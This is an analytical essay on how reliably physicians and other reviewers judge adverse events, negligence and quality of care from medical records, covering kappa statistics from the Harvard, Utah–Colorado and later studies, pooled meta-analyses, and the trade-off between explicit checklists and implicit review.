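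Brennan and colleagues point out that kappa for negligence rises to 0.49 if any evidence of negligence counts as a yes, and that the ICC of the confidence scores is 0.41. Physicians therefore seem to agree more on whether care was questionable than on whether it fell below the standard. They also note that only two teams took part in the test, and that an earlier pilot with many more physicians found better agreement on negligence. Brennan and colleagues take the two reviews' similar totals (13 and 16 negligent injuries) as a sign that their overall estimates are accurate. That inference is weak, as it was for the similar percentages in the veterans' and Harvard studies.

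The later study used 1992 records from Utah and Colorado. *The reliability of medical record review for estimating adverse event rates* (Thomas and colleagues, 2002) compared three independent reviews of 500 of these records. Kappa was 0.40 to 0.41 for adverse events and 0.19 to 0.23 for negligent adverse events.

The kappa for adverse events was lower in Utah and Colorado (0.40) than in New York, although the researchers had tried to improve the training. Two investigators trained all the reviewers in Utah and Colorado, whereas six directors had trained the New York reviewers separately. But the New York test had an advantage because each side of the comparison combined two physicians' scores and had a supervisor to settle disputes. If the 0.40 describes single physicians, as it seems to, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.57 for the average of two, close to the New York result.

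Negligent injuries are rare, and rarity alone lowers kappa, which could explain part of the drop. A Dutch study largely avoids this problem because its reviewers judged preventability only after finding an adverse event, and they often judged the event preventable. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018), a hospital committee judged the records of 50 deceased patients a second time without access to its earlier verdicts. One specialist read each record and presented it to the committee, which decided as a group. The committee found adverse events in 25 records the first time and 28 the second, including 22 of the same records, for a kappa of 0.64. On preventability, it repeated its verdict for 15 of 23 adverse events, for a kappa of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.65). It judged 17 of the 23 preventable in the first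 round and 11 in the second.

The verdict on preventability may have depended on who presented the case. Kappa was 0.64 when the same specialist presented it both times and 0.03 when the specialist changed. Changing the specialist made little difference to agreement on adverse events, with kappas of 0.61 and 0.66. The paper gives 57% as the raw agreement on preventability with the same presenter, which must be a mistake because kappa cannot exceed raw agreement. The other published figures imply that the committee repeated its verdict on 10 of 12 events with the same presenter and on 5 of 11 with a different one. Groups this small could differ by chance, and some specialists may have remembered their cases.

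Klein and colleagues suspect that agreement was low because preventability was not clearly defined. Their committee called an event preventable if, in retrospect, some measure could have prevented it, which leaves each reviewer to decide which measures would have been reasonable to expect. Reviewers judging negligence must similarly decide what to expect of an ordinary practitioner, while the injury itself is more often visible in the record.

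### How strict reviewers are, and how many must agree

Reviewers also disagree about whether medical care injured a patient. *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (Localio and colleagues, 1996) analysed 7,533 pairs of reviews by 127 physicians in New York. In 12.9% of cases, the two physicians were in extreme disagreement about whether an adverse event had occurred. Both found one in only 10%.

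Physicians' rates of finding at least slight evidence of an adverse event ranged from 9.9% to 43.7%, even after Localio and colleagues standardised the results. The physicians averaged about 119 reviews each. If all of them had a true rate of 25%, most physicians with that many reviews would fall between about 17% and 33% by chance. Rates would vary more among physicians with fewer reviews, but Localio and colleagues found the overall variation too large to be due to chance. Physicians with more experience reviewing records tended to agree better.

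Studdert, Brennan and Thomas responded to these findings with extra checks in Utah and Colorado. If the rate of adverse events a physician reviewer reported was at least two standard deviations from the state average, the investigators re-examined that reviewer's records. If 10% or more of the reviewer's adverse events did not meet the study's definition, other physicians reviewed all of those records again. This test catches reviewers who find too many injuries, but not those who miss them. The investigators also inspected a summary of every reported adverse event and removed false positives. Such checks make reviewers more consistent but tend to lower the reported rate.

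The rate also depends on how many reviewers must agree. Thomas and colleagues found that their rates varied substantially with how much agreement and confidence they required, and they concluded that the Institute of Medicine's figures were similarly sensitive. In the duplicate reviews in New York, 22% of the 318 records contain an adverse event and 7.9% contain a negligent one if one positive review is enough. If both reviews must be positive, the figures fall to 11% and 1.3%.

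Small differences in method may also explain part of a larger discrepancy between countries. An Australian study modelled closely on the Harvard method found adverse events in 16.6% of admissions, compared with 2.9% in Utah and Colorado. After Studdert, Brennan and Thomas adjusted for known differences between the studies, the Australian rate was still four times as high. It is unclear from the rates alone whether Australian hospitals harmed more patients or Australian reviewers were more willing to report harm.

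Agreement also varies with the kind of error. Localio and colleagues found it highest for wound infections and lowest for failures to diagnose or treat. Missed diagnoses are also among the events reviewers most often call negligent. In further results from the New York study, reviewers attributed 75% of diagnostic mishaps to negligence, but only 17% of surgical adverse events (Leape, 1991). In one case, a doctor did a limited examination of a man with rectal bleeding, found nothing and reassured him. Twenty-two months later, the man had colon cancer that had spread to his liver. The reviewers judged that proper investigation might have found the cancer while it was still curable. To reach that verdict, they had to estimate how suspicious the early signs should have seemed, even though they already knew the diagnosis.

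The severity of the injury may influence the verdict too. The New York reviewers found negligence in 51% of fatal adverse events but in only 22% of those where the patient recovered within a month. Worse care may cause worse injuries, but knowing that a patient died can also make care look worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney tested this effect in an experiment, reported in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991). In Utah and Colorado, the trainers told reviewers to keep severity separate from negligence. The published totals imply that these reviewers found negligence in about 39% of fatal adverse events. Projected to the whole country, the New York findings imply 120,000 deaths a year from negligence, and the Utah and Colorado findings imply fewer than 25,000. Studdert, Brennan and Thomas mention the training as a possible reason for the difference, but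 also say that care may have been better in Utah and Colorado.

### Expert opinions on malpractice claims

Experts also judge the quality of care for courts and insurers when patients sue. For *Variation in Expert Opinion in Medical Malpractice Review*, Posner, Caplan and Cheney (1996) had pairs of anesthesiologists independently judge whether care had been appropriate in 103 malpractice claims. The pairs agreed on 62% of the claims, and kappa was 0.37. Experts on opposite sides of a lawsuit could therefore disagree often even if neither was partisan.

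In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anesthesiologists reviewed 48 reports of mishaps and agreed on the appropriateness of care more than expected by chance (p < 0.0001). The paper presents this as a favourable sign for common standards of care. But with 42 opinions on every report, even slight agreement would be statistically significant, so the p-value doesn't show that any two of these reviewers would usually agree.

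Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) found better agreement in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, a study of 1,452 closed claims from five insurers. Reviewers judged whether a medical error had caused the patient's injury. They had the insurer's file as well as the medical record and spent an average of 1.6 hours on each claim. For the 148 claims that a second physician reviewed, kappa was 0.78 for injury and 0.63 for error, though the confidence interval for error was very wide (0.12 to 0.74). The lower kappa for error cannot be explained by errors being rare, because reviewers found them in 63% of the claims.

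Kappa for whether an error had occurred was 0.80 in surgical claims but only 0.42 in claims about missed or delayed diagnosis. When Studdert and colleagues excluded the claims that the first reviewer had considered close calls, kappa rose to 0.80 overall and 0.63 for diagnosis claims. Reviewers could thus often tell which of their judgments were unreliable, but diagnosis claims remained difficult to judge even when they felt fairly sure.

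### Negligent injuries and malpractice claims

Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched the Harvard study's New York records with malpractice claims across the state to see whether the patients with negligent injuries were the ones who sued. Of the 280 patients with negligent injuries, 8 had filed claims, and the share was about 1.5% after weighting the sample to represent the state. The state had an estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, a ratio of 7.6 to 1.

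The claims that patients filed often seemed to lack a basis. Studdert, Brennan and Thomas report the New York team's estimate that only about one-sixth of claims involved a negligent injury and more than half involved no identifiable injury. In Utah and Colorado, the reviewers had found negligence in 4 of 18 matched claims and no adverse event in 10. Negligent injuries outnumbered claims there too, by 5.1 to 1 in Utah and 6.7 to 1 in Colorado.

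These findings drew criticism from opposite sides. Richard Anderson, chairman of a malpractice insurer, wrote in *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate* that flaws in the study made its data almost useless for public policy. In *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions*, Baker (2005) accepted that most people with negligent injuries never sue, because studies using different methods have confirmed it. But he wrote that the finding that most claims lack negligence has a "small and precarious empirical base", and that the Harvard data could equally support the opposite conclusion. The New York sample contained only 51 claims. In Utah and Colorado, 4 of 18 cases involved negligence, so the true share could be from about 6% to 48%.

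Studies that start from claims report a closer match between judgments of care and payments. Taragin and colleagues (1992; reprinted in the Congressional Record, 1995) studied 8,231 closed claims in New Jersey and concluded that unjustified payments were probably uncommon. However, the insurer itself had judged whether the physician's care was defensible. In the 2006 study, which used outside reviewers, 73% of the claims with an error were paid, compared with 28% of those without one. The share paid rose steadily with the reviewer's confidence that there had been an error, from 19% at the lowest score to 84% at the highest.

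### How much of the mismatch could be reviewer error?

*Is the System at Fault, or Its Players?* (2000), a letter about a similar mismatch in anesthesia cases, describes the peer review used in the research and the legal system as two possible sources. To see how peer review could contribute, suppose that 100 of 10,000 records contain a truly negligent injury, and that reviewers detect 70% of these and wrongly flag 2% of the rest. They would flag 70 records correctly and 198 wrongly, so only 26% of the flagged records would contain a negligent injury.

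These error rates are plausible. If reviewers made errors independently at these rates, kappa would be 0.18, just below the 0.19 to 0.23 that Thomas and colleagues reported. The comparison is rough because their kappas came from records that nurses had already screened, and negligence is more common in such records.

Errors of this size would make injured patients seem less likely to sue than they are. In the example, reviewers flag 268 negligent injuries when there are only 100. If the New York study overcounted by the same factor, the true ratio would be about 2.8 negligent injuries per claim, not the reported 7.6. If none of the wrongly flagged patients had sued, the share of patients with truly negligent injuries who filed a claim would be about 6% instead of 1.5%, so the great majority still would not have sued.

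Reviewers found negligence in only one-sixth of the claims. Seeing negligence where there was none cannot explain this low share, because such errors would raise it. Missed negligence could explain it, but reviewers would have to miss a lot. If all the claims were valid, reviewers who detect 70% of negligent injuries would find negligence in 70% of the claims. With the example's error rates, a finding of one-sixth implies that about 22% of the claims were valid. For 60% to be valid, reviewers would have to detect only about 26% of negligent injuries.

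The repeat reviews do not rule out such a low detection rate. When one New York review found negligence, the chance that the other did too was only about 28%. Reviewers may miss most negligent injuries, or many of the injuries they call negligent may not be. Two reviews of each record are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

A follow-up of 46 litigated cases from New York provides some evidence that reviewers are not very poor at detecting negligence. Studdert, Brennan and Thomas report that in all but three, the reviewers' judgments of negligence were close to later assessments by the insurers' experts, but they doubt that assessments made for insurers are truly independent. Some of the mismatch may come from definitions rather than errors in judgment. Of the ten Utah and Colorado claims in which reviewers found no adverse event, eight did not meet the study's basic criteria for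 one, so the reviewers never reached the question of negligence.

Reviewer error would explain less of the disagreement between payments and reviewers' verdicts in the 2006 study. If both reviewers were equally accurate and their errors were independent, a kappa of 0.63 would mean that each was wrong in roughly 10% of claims about whether a medical error had occurred. Payments would then differ from a reviewer's verdict in about 10% of claims even if the legal outcome were always right, but they differed in 27%. After allowing for the reviewers' mistakes, the legal outcome would still be wrong in about 22% of claims. The true figure could be higher, because the reviewers knew whether each claim had led to payment, which may have biased their verdicts towards the outcome.

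## Pooled analyses of agreement studies

Kappas for judgments of medical care range from about 0.2 in some studies to about 0.8 in others, so a single study is a poor guide to how well reviewers usually agree. Three syntheses have looked for a general pattern. The earliest, by Goldman in *JAMA* in 1992, covered physicians' peer assessments of quality. Te lists it among the works that showed how much reviewers vary, which weakened the case for using record review to count preventable deaths. Lilford and colleagues (2007) then pooled agreement figures for judgments of quality in general, and *Measurement of patient safety* (Hanskamp-Sebregts, Zegers and colleagues, 2016) did the same for adverse events.

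### What the reviews included

Lilford and colleagues analysed 26 papers, with 66 separate comparisons, in which two or three raters independently judged the quality of care from case notes. Mean kappas ranged from 0.32 to 0.70, depending on the kind of review. Some papers contributed several comparisons, so the 66 comparisons provide less evidence than 66 separate studies would.

Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues searched five databases up to February 2015. They included studies that described the review method in detail, measured adverse events in a wide variety of patients and gave data on reliability or validity. They found 25 such studies from 3,915 citations and some hand searching. Fifteen used the Harvard method, and ten used the Global Trigger Tool, which the Institute for Healthcare Improvement developed to help hospitals track their own rates of harm.

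In both the Harvard method and the Global Trigger Tool, a physician makes the final judgment after a first screening for triggers. The Global Trigger Tool has more triggers (47 to 55, compared with 16 to 18), but fewer questions for the physician and a limit of 20 minutes per record. It also counts milder injuries, including those that required only extra monitoring or treatment.

| Method and question | Studies | Range of kappas | Pooled kappa |
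|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool, adverse event | 10 | 0.34 to 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Harvard method, adverse event | 14 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Harvard method, preventability | 10 | 0.19 to 0.76 | 0.48 |

The ranges are more informative than the averages. The ten published kappas for the Global Trigger Tool average 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so a hospital that adopts the tool could see agreement well above or below that average. About half of the studies gave no confidence interval, so Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues weighted each kappa by the number of records reviewed and could not formally assess how much the studies differed beyond chance. The difference in agreement between the two methods was not statistically significant after they adjusted for the prevalence of adverse events (p = 0.086).

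The preventability row also seems to include the original Harvard study's kappa of 0.24, although the physicians in that study were judging negligence.

### Explicit criteria and outcome questions

Lilford and colleagues found better agreement in reviews that used explicit criteria than in implicit ones. They also found better agreement on outcomes, including adverse effects of treatment, than on errors in the process of care.

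Studies in which reviewers answered both questions about the same records support the finding about outcomes. The New York physicians, for example, agreed much better on adverse events than on negligence. *Health Care Quality*, a summary of research funded by a US government agency, describes a study in which nurses and physicians examined the same records. Their agreement was fair to moderate on whether a complication had occurred, but only a little better than chance on the quality of care. Differences between patients cannot explain these gaps, but reviewers may have answered yes more often to one question than to the other.

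The finding about explicit criteria is harder to interpret because it comes from comparing different studies. Researchers tend to write criteria for conditions that have clear guidelines, and to choose items that a reader can look up in the notes. Checking whether staff took a chest X-ray is a different task from judging whether care was adequate, and the studies often also differ in their patients and in how common the fault is. Any of these differences could raise kappa even if written criteria had no effect. To isolate the effect of the criteria, researchers have to apply both kinds of review to the same records.

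The 2016 synthesis cannot show whether explicit criteria improve agreement, because reviewers use implicit judgment for the final verdict in both of its methods. The triggers used in those methods are closer to explicit criteria, though. *A Systematic Review of Methods for Medical Record Analysis* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2021) covered studies of the two methods from 2000 to 2017 and compared agreement at the two stages. Agreement was moderate to substantial on whether a trigger was present and moderate to good on whether there was an adverse event. By those labels, agreement on the triggers was not clearly better. A written criterion may not help much if it is vague, as with the Harvard trigger of an unexpected event during the stay.

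### Number, experience and training of reviewers

Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues expected better agreement in studies with few reviewers, experienced reviewers and more training. They tested each expectation in the 20 studies with suitable data, 13 of which reported the length of training.

| Feature of the study | Studies | Pooled kappa (95% interval) | p, adjusted for prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
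| Up to 5 reviewers | 7 | 0.80 (0.66 to 0.94) | 0.006 |
| 6 to 20 reviewers | 7 | 0.52 (0.40 to 0.64) | |
| More than 20 reviewers | 6 | 0.54 (0.50 to 0.59) | |
| Under 100 records per reviewer | 7 | 0.71 (0.58 to 0.84) | 0.062 |
| 100 to 300 records per reviewer | 6 | 0.51 (0.43 to 0.58) | |
| Over 300 records per reviewer | 7 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.62) | |
| Under 1 day of training | 4 | 0.53 (0.37 to 0.68) | 0.809 |
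| 1 day of training | 4 | 0.56 (0.25 to 0.87) | |
| More than 1 day of training | 5 | 0.57 (0.45 to 0.67) | |

Only the number of reviewers made a significant difference after the adjustment. Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues ran five such tests, but the result is fairly robust to that number because its p-value of 0.006 is below even a threshold of 0.01. The choice of method is also unlikely to explain the result. All six studies with more than 20 reviewers used the Harvard method rather than the Global Trigger Tool, but kappa differed by only 0.10 between the two methods, while it was more than 0.25 higher in small groups of reviewers than in large ones.

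The small groups had the least training, with a median of six hours. Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues suggest that a few people who work closely together come to share a definition of harm. If so, a kappa of 0.80 among them may not apply to reviewers elsewhere. Two hospitals could each have a team whose members agree closely, yet the teams could still disagree with each other about the same record. Using small teams would then help keep one hospital's figures consistent over time but would be a poor way to compare hospitals.

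Unexpectedly, reviewers with the least experience, measured by the number of records each had read for a study, agreed best. But that number reflects workload as much as skill, and it excludes earlier experience. Among the New York physicians, those with more reviewing experience tended to agree better.

The figures for training are too imprecise to show whether it helps. The interval for one day of training runs from 0.25 to 0.87, which is consistent with a large benefit, no benefit or harm. Teams may also train reviewers for longer when they expect the task to be difficult, which would hide a real benefit in a comparison between studies.

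### How well did the adjustment for prevalence work?

Lilford and colleagues found that kappa varied with how common poor care was. Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues found no significant association between kappa and the prevalence of adverse events, perhaps because prevalence varied less in their studies (2.9% to 27%) than in the earlier review (2.8% to 58.9%).

However, even the narrower range should affect kappa. The earlier pair of hypothetical reviewers, who catch 80% of true faults and wrongly flag 5% of other records, would have a kappa of 0.24 if 2.9% of the records contained an adverse event and 0.59 if 27% did. An effect of this size could easily go unnoticed among only 20 studies that also differed in many other ways.

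The adjustment may also have used the wrong prevalence. The lowest figure, 2.9%, is the same as the rate for all hospital admissions in the Utah and Colorado study, but the kappas in that study came from records that nurses had flagged, where adverse events are much more common. In New York, the rate was 3.7% among all patients but between 11% and 22% in the records used to test agreement. A model that uses the rate for all patients can correct only part of the effect of prevalence on kappa. The advantage of small groups might therefore shrink with better data, especially because those groups found more adverse events on average (17.1%) than the larger ones.

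Prevalence is an even bigger problem for questions about preventability. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, a more recent meta-analysis, cites studies in which reviewers judged from 6% to 83% of adverse events preventable. If those were the true shares, the two hypothetical reviewers would have a kappa of 0.37 at 6% and 0.36 at 83%, but 0.59 if 40% of the events were preventable. Because kappa rises and then falls as prevalence increases, a linear adjustment would not work over this range.

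### Tetrachoric correlation

Because of this problem, Lilford and colleagues suggested that researchers consider the tetrachoric correlation, which is used for yes-or-no verdicts. Researchers assume that each reviewer forms a graded impression of how poor the care was and says "poor" if that impression passes a personal cut-off. They also assume that these impressions follow bell curves. They can then estimate each reviewer's cut-off from the share of records that the reviewer calls poor. Given those cut-offs, they can use the share that both reviewers call poor to estimate the correlation between their impressions. The polychoric correlation applies the same idea to scales with more than two answers.

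In the earlier example of two physicians who each flagged 5 of 100 deaths and agreed on 2, kappa was 0.37 and the tetrachoric correlation was about 0.71. If physicians with the same correlation each flagged half of the deaths, their kappa would be 0.50. Because kappa changes with the share of cases flagged even when the tetrachoric correlation does not, the correlation is better suited to comparing studies in which faults are rare with studies in which they are common.

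In the New York data, the tetrachoric correlation is about 0.85 for adverse events and 0.57 for negligence. If negligence had been as common as adverse events, a correlation of 0.57 would have produced a kappa of about 0.33 instead of 0.24. The rarity of negligence therefore explains roughly a quarter of the gap between its kappa and the 0.61 for adverse events. The rest of the gap suggests that negligence was also harder to agree on. These estimates are rough because both reviews found negligence in only four records.

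A single two-by-two table is not enough to test the tetrachoric correlation's assumption of bell curves, because two cut-offs and a correlation can fit any such table. The correlation also ignores differences in how harsh reviewers are, which matter to a doctor or patient whose case depends on the verdict. A strict reviewer and a lenient one who rank all the records identically would have a correlation of 1, even if they gave opposite verdicts on a third of them.

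Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues point to specific agreement as a practical measure, which gives separate figures for positive and negative verdicts. In New York, an adverse event found by one review had a 67% chance of being found by the other, compared with 28% for negligence. Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues could not pool such figures because most studies had not published the two-by-two table, which is also needed to calculate the tetrachoric correlation.

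### Publication bias

Both syntheses warn that published kappas may be too high, because researchers are less likely to publish an embarrassing result. This bias can be larger when individual studies are less precise. Hogan and colleagues' study was large, but its kappa of 0.45 still had a confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.66. If many teams ran studies of that precision, the true kappa was always 0.45, and only teams with a result above 0.40 published it, the published kappas would average about 0.51. An inflation of 0.06 would not turn poor agreement into good, but it is more than half the difference in kappa between the Global Trigger Tool and the Harvard method.

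This bias may also affect the two methods differently. Most of the Global Trigger Tool studies aimed to measure reliability, so a low kappa would have been their main result. Most of the Harvard-method studies aimed to measure rates of harm and reported kappa as a check, so there was a reason to publish them whatever the kappa was. However, Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues found no significant link between a study's aim and its kappa after adjusting for prevalence (p = 0.572).

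### More recent reviews

Reviews since 2020 have not changed these estimates much. In 2021, Klein and colleagues reported agreement close to the 2016 figures, but the two reviews cover many of the same years, so the similarity is not independent confirmation. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* instead examines how well the tools pick out records with adverse events. If a physician's verdict decides whether a trigger was right, errors in that verdict will distort the predictive values too.

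Poor reporting still makes it harder to synthesize these studies well. In *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, Griffey, Adler and colleagues (2026) write that incomplete reporting makes studies in this field hard to interpret and reproduce. Their checklist has 44 items for researchers to report, including the setting and which patients were eligible. If future studies include these details, people who synthesize them could more easily separate the effect of a method from the effect of the cases.

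Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues also found no study that tested either method against an outside standard, such as autopsies, clinical registries or direct observation of care. They call this alarming because researchers so widely treat record review as the best measure of harm. Ten years later, Griffey and colleagues still describe record review as the gold standard, and add that algorithms that detect adverse events are based on reviewers' clinical judgment. Developers who base such an algorithm on one physician's verdict per record risk building that physician's mistakes into it.

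## Implicit and explicit review compared on the same records

For their 2010 report, Hutchinson and colleagues had the same people review the same records with and without written criteria, to isolate the effect of those criteria on agreement.

### Two methods in nine hospitals

Hutchinson and colleagues recruited 38 reviewers at nine English hospitals: 16 doctors in specialist training, 13 nurses and other clinical staff, and nine audit staff without clinical training. Each reviewed up to 50 records of patients admitted because their COPD or heart failure had worsened. Reviewers began with a structured implicit review, which the study report calls "holistic", and scored the care overall from 1 to 10. They then reviewed the same records against a list of criteria. Hutchinson and colleagues chose this order because searching the notes for the criteria first might have changed how reviewers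 judged the care. The training day used only stroke cases, and the trainers did not try to align the reviewers' personal standards.

The reviewers completed 1,473 implicit and 1,389 explicit reviews of 684 records. Within each staff group, reviewers agreed more when they used explicit criteria. The average ICC for doctors was 0.52 for implicit scores and 0.88 for explicit ones, compared with 0.46 and 0.74 for nurses and other clinical staff, and 0.47 and 0.61 for audit staff. The comparison slightly favoured implicit review because Hutchinson and colleagues converted only the implicit scores to ranks, which removes most differences in how harshly reviewers score.

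The doctors' 0.88 is probably too high. Hutchinson and colleagues gave more weight to ICCs with less statistical uncertainty, and an ICC close to 1 has very little. One pair of doctors with an ICC of 0.96 on only 14 records dominates the average, while the other three teams of doctors had ICCs of 0.64 or 0.65. Weighting by the number of records instead gives the doctors about 0.68 for explicit review and 0.34 for implicit review. Both figures are much lower than before, but the gap between them is about the same.

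Nine teams of two or three colleagues have an ICC for both methods.

| Team | Condition | Records, implicit / explicit | Implicit ICC | Explicit ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, hospital B | Heart failure | 49 / 46 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Doctors, hospital G | COPD | 48 / 50 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Doctors, hospital F | Heart failure | 18 / 14 | −0.03 | 0.96 |
| Doctors, hospital E | Heart failure | 12 / 12 | −0.44 | 0.64 |
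| Nurses/clinical, hospital D | Heart failure | 21 / 21 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Nurses/clinical, hospital D | COPD | 49 / 48 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Nurses/clinical, hospital J | COPD | 26 / 25 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Nurses/clinical, hospital H | Heart failure | 48 / 50 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Audit staff, hospital A | COPD | 48 / 29 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Six teams agreed better when they used explicit criteria. The other three, which had agreed best without criteria, agreed slightly less well with them. Criteria may mainly help reviewers who would otherwise disagree. But chance could produce some of this pattern, since a team that agreed unusually well by luck on one task would tend to agree less well on the next.

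Explicit criteria don't guarantee agreement either. The team at hospital H had a list of items to look up and reached only 0.27. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that large studies with explicit criteria should train reviewers to reach at least 0.75, and only two of these nine teams reached that level.

### Doctors, nurses and audit staff

Reviewers from different professions agreed less on implicit scores than reviewers from the same profession. For overall care, the ICC was 0.43 between doctors and nurses or other clinical staff, and 0.24 between doctors and audit staff. The difference was larger for the initial management of the illness. Doctors agreed well with each other about it (0.70), but not with nurses (0.25) or audit staff (0.03).

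The reviewers' written comments suggest that the professions disagreed partly because they looked at different parts of the care. Nurses wrote more about care plans, the timing of drugs, discharge arrangements and what staff had told the patient. Doctors wrote more about diagnosis and treatment, and they were more willing to give an opinion. In their comments on overall COPD care, doctors made an explicit judgment in 93% of reviews, compared with 69% for nurses and other clinical staff and 46% for audit staff. Many audit staff only listed what the notes contained, sometimes word for word.

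With explicit criteria, the three groups performed more alike. Each completed about 95% of the items on the form, and their average quality scores were between 75% and 79%. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use cheaper reviewers, but similar averages do not prove that a nurse and a doctor would give the same record the same score.

Explicit review can cost much less than implicit review. An explicit review of a COPD record took a nurse about 15 minutes and cost £5.57 in staff time, while an implicit review took a doctor about 18 minutes and cost £10.16. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a hospital would need implicit reviews from three doctors, at about £30 per record, to match the reliability of one nurse's explicit review, however one weights the ICCs. These figures exclude the cost of writing the criteria, which matters less the more records a hospital reviews.

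Hutchinson and colleagues also treat similar average scores as evidence that the two methods agree, although two methods can have the same average and still rank the records in opposite orders. The doctors' average was 77% with implicit review and 79% with criteria, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). But the report's plots of individual records show that implicit scores tended to be lower than criterion scores where care was poor and higher where it was good. Reviewers using their own judgment can let one serious fault outweigh many things done correctly, which is not possible when the score is the percentage of criteria met.

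### Nurses' criteria and physicians' judgment

Agreement between the methods was far lower in the study by Weingart, Davis and colleagues (2002) of 1,025 patients aged 65 or over at 42 hospitals in California and Connecticut. A computer program had flagged most of the patients for one of 20 possible complications, and the rest were controls. Nurses reviewed the records with explicit criteria, and physicians reviewed the same records implicitly.

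| Question | Surgical patients, kappa | Medical patients, kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a complication? | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Was there a quality problem? | 0.00 | 0.13 |

When physicians rejected a complication that a nurse had confirmed, they said it was insignificant, part of a related diagnosis, or present on admission. When they rejected a quality problem, they said it was unavoidable, present on admission, harmless, or a small lapse in otherwise satisfactory care.

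Some of these reasons are better than others. If a problem was present on admission, the hospital's staff did not cause it, and criteria that count it against them are faulty. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a lapse is too small to matter. But the absence of harm is a poor defence of a decision, because a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking for allergies has made the same mistake whether or not the patient reacts. Weingart and colleagues suggest that physicians may not regard a problem as substandard care if it is common in every hospital. If so, explicit criteria are useful because they include faults that doctors have stopped noticing.

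The kappa of 0.00 means that physicians found problems in the records flagged by nurses no more often than chance would predict. A higher threshold among physicians cannot fully explain this. If nurses flagged 40 of 100 records and physicians flagged only the 10 most serious of these, kappa would still be 0.29. According to *Peer review organizations may need to reconsider*, a US government summary of the study, physicians also found quality problems that nurses had not, in up to 31% of cases for some complications, such as bleeding after a procedure. Nurses found problems that physicians had not in up to 52% of cases, for example when surgical patients fell or broke a hip in hospital.

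Weingart and colleagues varied the reviewers' profession and the review method together, so their study cannot show which caused the disagreement. The English results suggest that profession does not fully explain it, because doctors and nurses there had an ICC of 0.43 when both used implicit review. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different patients, questions and statistics.

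Brook and Appel showed in *Quality-of-Care Assessment* (1973) how much a verdict can depend on the method of review. They applied five methods of peer review to the care of 296 patients. The share of patients judged to have received adequate care ranged from 1.4% to 63.2%, and explicit criteria for the process of care produced the lowest figure. A strict pass mark alone can produce a figure that low. If doctors met each of 37 criteria 90% of the time, independently, about 2% of patients would receive care that met all 37.

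Ashton and colleagues (1999), cited by Hutchinson and colleagues, found that implicit review could depend heavily on the reviewer and be less reliable than explicit review for individual patients. This is a good reason to prefer explicit criteria only if they measure the right thing.

### How reliability limits validity

Validity here means how closely a score follows the true quality of care. As before, the noise-free part of a score is the average score the record would get from all the reviewers who might use the method, and the reliability, r, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from that part.

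Noise adds to the spread of the scores without making them follow quality any better. The standard deviation of the noise-free part is √r times that of the whole score, so noise reduces the correlation with quality by the same factor:

correlation of score with quality = √r × correlation of noise-free part with quality

The last correlation cannot be greater than 1, so a score's correlation with quality cannot be greater than √r. A single British verdict on preventability, with a reliability (r) of 0.27, could correlate at most 0.52 with whether the outcome was actually preventable.

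Better reliability raises this limit, but a reliable checklist can still measure the wrong thing. In an invented example, implicit scores have a reliability of 0.49 and their noise-free part correlates 0.9 with quality, so one implicit review correlates √0.49 × 0.9 = 0.63 with quality. A checklist has a reliability of 0.75, but it omits much of what matters, so its noise-free part correlates only 0.6 with quality. One checklist review then correlates √0.75 × 0.6 = 0.52 with quality, which makes it less valid than the implicit review despite being more reliable.

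Averaging several reviews makes the difference larger:

| Reviews averaged | Implicit review, correlation with quality | Checklist, correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| No limit | 0.90 | 0.60 |

In this example, one implicit review is better than any number of checklist reviews, because adding reviewers can remove noise but can't make up for an item missing from the checklist.

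With the other figures unchanged, a single implicit review is better than the checklist only if its reliability is above one third. The British and American judgments of preventability are below this threshold, at 0.27 and 0.23. The English doctors' scores for overall care are above it at 0.52, but weighting their ICCs by the number of records lowers this to 0.34, almost exactly the threshold. With two reviews per record, implicit review would do better than the checklist even if the reliability of a single review were 0.27, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.56.

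A hospital could also combine one implicit review with one checklist. If the two scores are related only through quality, their best weighted combination correlates 0.71 with quality, almost as high as the 0.73 from two implicit reviews. A nurse could do the checklist for about half the cost of a second doctor's review. The gain would be smaller if both scores left out the same faults, or if one person did both reviews and carried a mistaken impression from one to the other.

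The figures of 0.9 and 0.6 are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. Researchers can only compare review scores with partial measures of quality. In *A new implicit review instrument for measuring quality of care*, two paediatric emergency physicians used a five-item form to score the care of 178 very ill children in four rural emergency departments. Reliability was 0.48 for one physician's scores and 0.65 for the average of two physicians' scores. Two pharmacists separately looked for doctors' medication errors in the care of the 129 children who had been given or prescribed drugs. The average quality score was 26.5 out of 35 for children with an error and 28.0 for the others (p = 0.076).

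That difference corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.16. Nobody could have predicted such a weak correlation from the ICC, since a reliability of 0.65 allows one as high as 0.81. The scores may still have been good measures of care as a whole, because drug errors are only one part of it.

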